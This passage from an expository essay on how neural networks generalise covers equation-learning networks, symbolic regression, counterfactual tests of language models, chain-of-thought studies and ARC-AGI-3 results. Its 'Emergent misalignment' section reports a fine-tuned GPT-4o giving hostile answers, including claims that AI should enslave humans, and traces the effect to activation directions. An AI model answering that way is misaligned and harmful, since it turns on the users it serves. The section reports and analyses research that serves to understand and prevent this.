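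Training has three stages. For the first quarter, the weights change freely. A penalty on the size of the weights then drives most of them towards zero. For the last 5% of training, the penalty is off, weights close to zero are fixed at zero, and the others adjust to the data. Without this last stage, the penalty would leave the remaining weights too small.

Held-out data from the training range can't show which trained network has the right formula, as with the sine and the polynomial that Aguilar and colleagues compared. Martius and Lampert therefore also favour simplicity. They rank the networks by error on held-out data and by number of active units, and choose the one with the smallest sum of squared ranks. A network ranked third for error and second for simplicity scores 9 + 4 = 13, so it beats one ranked first for error and fifth for simplicity, which scores 1 + 25 = 26.

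The first test was a pendulum. Its angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂ both ranged from −2 to 2 in training, and the noise was 0.01. The network learned sin(−x₁) for one output and 0.103x₂ for the other, whose true coefficient is 0.102. The next table gives root-mean-square errors, where "near" means inputs up to 1.5 times the training range and "far" means inputs up to twice the range. Both exclude the training region.

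| Target | Network | Inside | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | EQL | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Pendulum | Ordinary tanh network | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
| Formula with a triple product | EQL | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.350 |
| Formula with a triple product | EQL without cosines | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Formula with a triple product | Ordinary tanh network | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.400 |
| Pendulum on a moving cart | EQL | 0.010 | 0.062 | 0.180 |
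| Pendulum on a moving cart | Ordinary tanh network | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.195 |

EQL also predicted the positions of simulated robot arms with three to five joints. The target joint angles ranged up to 90° in either direction in training and up to 180° in the test. EQL's errors ranged from 0.018 to 0.036, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for ordinary networks.

### Wrong formulas that fit

The triple-product formula is ⅓[(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄], with training inputs between −1 and 1. In nine out of ten runs, EQL replaced the sine with a term built from x₁ cos(βx₁), where β is a fitted number. A simple version of this substitute, 2.9x cos(1.6x), stays within 0.09 of sin(πx) on [−1, 1]. But at x = 2 it is −5.8, while sin(πx) is 0, because the substitute's swings grow with x.

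The true formula needed fewer units, so the selection rule would have chosen it if training had found it. Instead, training stopped at a solution that no small change to the weights could improve. Removing cosines from the available units solved the problem, but this fix requires knowing which units to remove.

The selection rule can also choose the wrong formula. For a target containing x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4), EQL found an approximation with two waves whose phases shift with x₂. It used 5 active units, while the true formula needs at least 6. The approximation works well for x₂ between −2 and 2, which was the whole test range, and the far error was 0.026. It must fail further out, because the sum of two waves of fixed height is bounded, while the target term grows with x₂.

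The true equations for the pendulum on a cart contain divisions, which EQL could not represent, so the first premise of the argument from structure fails. EQL's error inside the training range was still 0.010, the same as for targets it could represent exactly. EQL did worse than the ordinary network near the training range, and the two did about equally poorly far from it.

Martius and Lampert also applied EQL to real measurements of the X-ray energies of chemical elements, training on atomic numbers 10 to 91 and testing on 92 to 100. No exact formula exists, but the energy is roughly proportional to the square of the atomic number. Their usual rule for choosing a formula gave only this rough law, so they chose by validation error alone. A kernel machine did about as well as EQL on the few test elements, so extrapolating a short distance may not require the right equation.

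### Searching for formulas directly

Most symbolic regression programs search for formulas with an evolutionary method, altering and combining the better candidates. The number of possible formulas grows quickly with the number of operations. Three symbols and the four operations of arithmetic give 36 formulas with one operation, about 31 million with five and about 3 × 10¹⁵ with ten (counting different ways of writing the same formula separately). EQL avoids this search by using gradient descent, but it can get stuck on a wrong formula.

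Vafa and colleagues used a program called PySR, which could build formulas from only two masses and a distance. It recovered the law of gravity from the comparison model's accurate predictions but produced a nonsensical formula from the Transformer's. PySR's formula therefore summarises what the network has learned, and a strange one may simply mean that the predictions follow no short law.

Symbolic regression can handle larger systems if they break into small repeated parts. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and others adapted a graph neural network's architecture to the problem, trained it on orbits, and recovered Newton's law from it. A graph network can apply the same function to every pair of bodies, so symbolic regression only has to find a formula for one pair, however many planets there are.

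## Evidence from large language models

In the experiments on orbits and moving balls, researchers made the training data and knew exactly what was missing from it. Outsiders don't know what is missing from the training data of frontier models, the most capable language models of their time, because that data is mostly secret and includes a large share of the text on the internet. When a frontier model solves a problem that looks new, an outsider can't tell whether it applied a general rule or had trained on something very similar.

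Several kinds of experiment avoid this problem. Researchers can change the rules of a familiar task so that a memorised answer is wrong, or write new puzzles and keep them private. They can also fine-tune a model on data they made themselves and look for changes in its answers to unrelated questions. Training a model from scratch lets them control all its data, but such models are usually far smaller than frontier models.

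### Changing the rules of a familiar task

In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so the same digits add up to 82. The method is otherwise the same, so someone who understood column addition could switch bases by changing one number.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models on 11 tasks with altered rules of this kind. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition when it was prompted to reason step by step.

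| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood the instructions. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding explains only part of the drop. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, and GPT-4 did better in them than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Its accuracy seems to have depended more on how often a base appears in text than on how close it is to 10.

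When the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares, GPT-4's accuracy at telling legal openings from illegal ones fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. On logic problems whose premises contradict common sense, its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

GPT-4 was therefore not running a general addition procedure with the base as a setting, because its accuracy would then have been similar in every base. It also wasn't only recalling memorised sums, because sixteen worked examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, even though they cover a tiny share of the possible two-digit sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recall can coexist in one model.

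These results describe models from 2023. Repeating the tests today would give results that are harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues published their data and code, and newer models may have trained on them. Even in 2023, nobody outside the development teams knew how rare base-9 sums were in the training data. The altered tasks may also be slightly harder regardless of training, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

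### Chains of reasoning on controlled data

Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that these steps mostly reproduce patterns from the training data and fail when a problem differs even moderately from that data.

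One study trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. The letter shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The position shift moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer. Models solved every problem whose pair of operations had occurred in training. After training on three of the four possible pairs, a model solved 0.01% of problems with the fourth.

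The details suggest a narrower problem than a complete failure to combine known operations. The model always wrote the correct intermediate string and then almost always gave the wrong answer. If the missing pair is two letter shifts, a letter shift in first place is always followed by a position shift in the other three pairs, so the model could fit the data without reading the second instruction in those cases. Zhao and colleagues report that the model treated two letter shifts as a letter shift followed by a position shift. The failure resembles the shortcut bias that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe. The models learned the missing pair quickly when it made up about 0.015% of the examples in further training.

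Three pairs are also very few to learn from. Redhardt and colleagues found that large networks handled new combinations almost perfectly after training on enough tasks. The tests of length have the same weakness, because the models trained only on four-letter strings. They failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. In Zhou and colleagues' counting task, training on many lengths fixed the same failure.

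Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 to 1. When the two distributions don't overlap at all, Δ is 1 and the bound is more than 2B, which is no limit because the error can never exceed B. The theorem therefore allows failure outside the training support but doesn't predict it. A learner restricted to straight lines makes no error on 2 + 3x at x = 100, and Δ is 1 there too. (The bound also can't hold for every trained network as stated, since one that memorised its examples would have no training error and could still fail on new examples from the same source.)

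The experiments gave similar results for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and for two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the artificial data. So the failures also occur in larger networks. But the experiments tested what a model learns from a handful of artificial tasks, and a frontier model has trained on a far greater variety of problems.

### Inferring a fact that no example states

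Fine-tuning can also test whether a model can combine information scattered across training examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples that each revealed a small part of something hidden. In one experiment, the examples gave distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning.

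Latitude and longitude specify a place on the globe. Distances to two known cities usually narrow the possibilities to two places, and a third distance usually rules one of them out, so the data were enough to identify the hidden city. But a model could also have fitted the data by storing a separate distance for each known city, and it then could not have answered questions about the hidden city's country or food.

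In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could write a definition of f and work backwards from an output to its input. These abilities were unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex hidden structures.

The models had already learned a lot about the things they had to infer. Paris, biased coins and simple formulas all appear often in ordinary text, so fine-tuning had to select one of the possibilities learned in pretraining. The new feature of these experiments is that the examples were spread across thousands of training steps, rather than all placed in one prompt as in the in-context experiments with small models.

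### Emergent misalignment

A model may infer something from fine-tuning data that the researchers did not intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training requests were for insecure code to use in a security class, even though the code was the same.

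Every training prompt asked for code, so the data fitted "write insecure code" and "harm the user, whatever the request" equally well, and did not determine how far the behaviour should spread. Similarly, when one input never varied in training, Abbe and colleagues' networks learned functions that left it out. Here the request for code never varied, and the model learned a rule that only partly depended on it.

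Later in 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues traced the effect to a few directions in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from a text. They produced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters by training only nine small additions to its layers, called rank-one adapters. Each adapter takes the layer's input h and adds

(a·h)v

to the layer's output, where a and v are lists of numbers that training sets. An adapter can therefore push the activations only along the direction v, and the input affects only how hard it pushes. If a·h is about as large for a question about cooking as for the training prompts, both get nearly the same push.

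Soligo and colleagues also obtained a single direction by subtracting the average activations behind aligned answers from those behind misaligned ones. Removing this direction greatly reduced misaligned answers, even in models fine-tuned on different data with larger adapters. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, while two contributed to it only on the subject of the training data. Researchers at OpenAI reached a similar result in the same year using a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The feature with the strongest control over the behaviour was typical of text by morally dubious characters.

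A shift along one fixed direction has very few degrees of freedom, so a few thousand examples are plenty for a model to learn it, and it can then affect the response to almost any prompt. This low-dimensional structure lets the model generalise widely from narrow data, even though nobody intended it to.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation questions. The effect varied across questions, and the activations a question produced before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned the model's answer would be afterwards, so the spread depends on what the model had learned earlier. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the training data as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong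 example. This suggests that ordinary training tends to spread the misalignment, though a different method might still keep it narrow.

### From ARC puzzles to ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, who argued that deep networks generalise only locally, designed the ARC puzzles to test the ability he thought they lacked. Each puzzle in the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers do not help.

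In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation nevertheless suspects that training coverage has weakened both tests. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training data includes puzzles that closely resemble even the secret test puzzles. As evidence, the Foundation quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC puzzles use these colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model had clearly seen ARC data in training, but many of the puzzles are public, and the quote doesn't show how much of the model's score came from such training.

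NVIDIA's team won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with a 4-billion-parameter model that it trained on artificial puzzles and adapted further during the test. The model solved 24% of the private set. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25%, according to a press release from the winning team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

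ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer but no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people.

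The Foundation tries to make every game new. As a rough check, its designers ask whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. They also run random players for a million moves to make sure that players can't complete any level after the introductory one by luck alone.

People could solve every game in the Foundation's tests. The best frontier model scored 0.50% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the Standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The later scores in the next table come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026) on the December contest results.

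| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Developer's features enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's weights were the same in both settings, so training coverage can't explain the 37-point gap. Much of it probably reflects how well the model retains its earlier conclusions.

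The early scores may have been low partly for the same reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Some press comparisons exaggerated Astra's progress by ignoring the effect of such settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% compares two different harnesses.

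### Learned structure, or coverage and search

These scores could mean that frontier models have learned structure that carries over to unfamiliar games, for example that objects persist, that a control usually does the same thing each time, and that a few rules can explain many observations. Alternatively, they could mean that developers have trained the models on so many similar games that few new ones are far from a training example, and that the models close the remaining gap by search, trying one hypothesis after another until something fits.

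Astra's notes suggest that it used learned structure. It described each game in its own compact shorthand. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Written reasoning can be misleading, and some of Zhao and colleagues' models reached correct answers through incorrect steps. But on the Standard harness the notes are what Astra carries forward, so they probably guided its later moves.

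With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people. However, Astra's efficiency is hard to interpret because the benchmark counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning steps or retries inside the model. Astra may have considered and rejected many hypotheses between moves.

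Search helps some systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes entries that repeatedly refine their solution to each puzzle. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem, writing code, running it and examining the results.

The history of the tests gives the coverage objection stronger support. Models that did well on the older puzzles scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared, and scores rose steeply once developers could study the public games. The Foundation's view is that models still reason well only in fields that their training covers thoroughly and where a program can check the answers. But the new games also required exploration and a long memory, so a low first score doesn't show that the models had learned nothing general from the older puzzles.

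The two readings also overlap. Goddard and colleagues' Transformers could solve new tasks only after training on enough different ones, so wide coverage can help a network learn a general rule. Search also needs structure, because a few moves in a game are compatible with countless rules, and a system that finds the right one quickly must be good at choosing which to try. To tell the readings apart, we need to know whether a model still succeeds when nothing close to the test was in its training data, and how much trial and error it needs.

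A developer could test this by retraining a model without certain games. Suppose some games have keys that open doors and others have blocks that slide until they hit a wall. The developer would remove every game that combines the two mechanics but keep many that have only one of them. If the model has learned each mechanic separately, it should still handle the combination. If it relies on similar games instead, it should be less accurate the less a game resembles its closest match in the training data. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a frontier model, but Faisal reports that the winning contest entries are open source, so they may be able to run it on those.

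The amount of training data needed also helps distinguish learned structure from dense coverage. It should grow roughly in line with the number of possible games if a model relies on dense coverage, but much more slowly if the model has learned structure, as it did in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments.

To measure the role of search, researchers could limit a model's reasoning between moves and count how many rules it tries before finding the right one. In existing runs with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 98.6% at the maximum, which suggests that it didn't depend on long deliberation. But the run at "none" cost more, $23,457 compared with $17,332, so Astra may have compensated with more moves or longer notes. ARC Prize reports a comparison with human players only for the maximum setting.

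One way to update Wu and colleagues' method would be to change a rule partway through a game. If the key that moved a piece left starts moving it right, a model that tracks the game's rules should adjust after a move or two. A model that relies on similar games from training should keep making the usual prediction, as GPT-4 may have done when it carried at ten in base 9. People would need to play the same altered games for comparison, since they also take time to drop a habit.

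Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If scores collapse at launch and recover only after developers have trained on the public examples, that would favour coverage as the explanation. High scores on the first day would favour learned structure, provided the new tasks are unlike the old ones. From the start, models would need a harness that preserves their reasoning, because otherwise a low score could again reflect poor memory.
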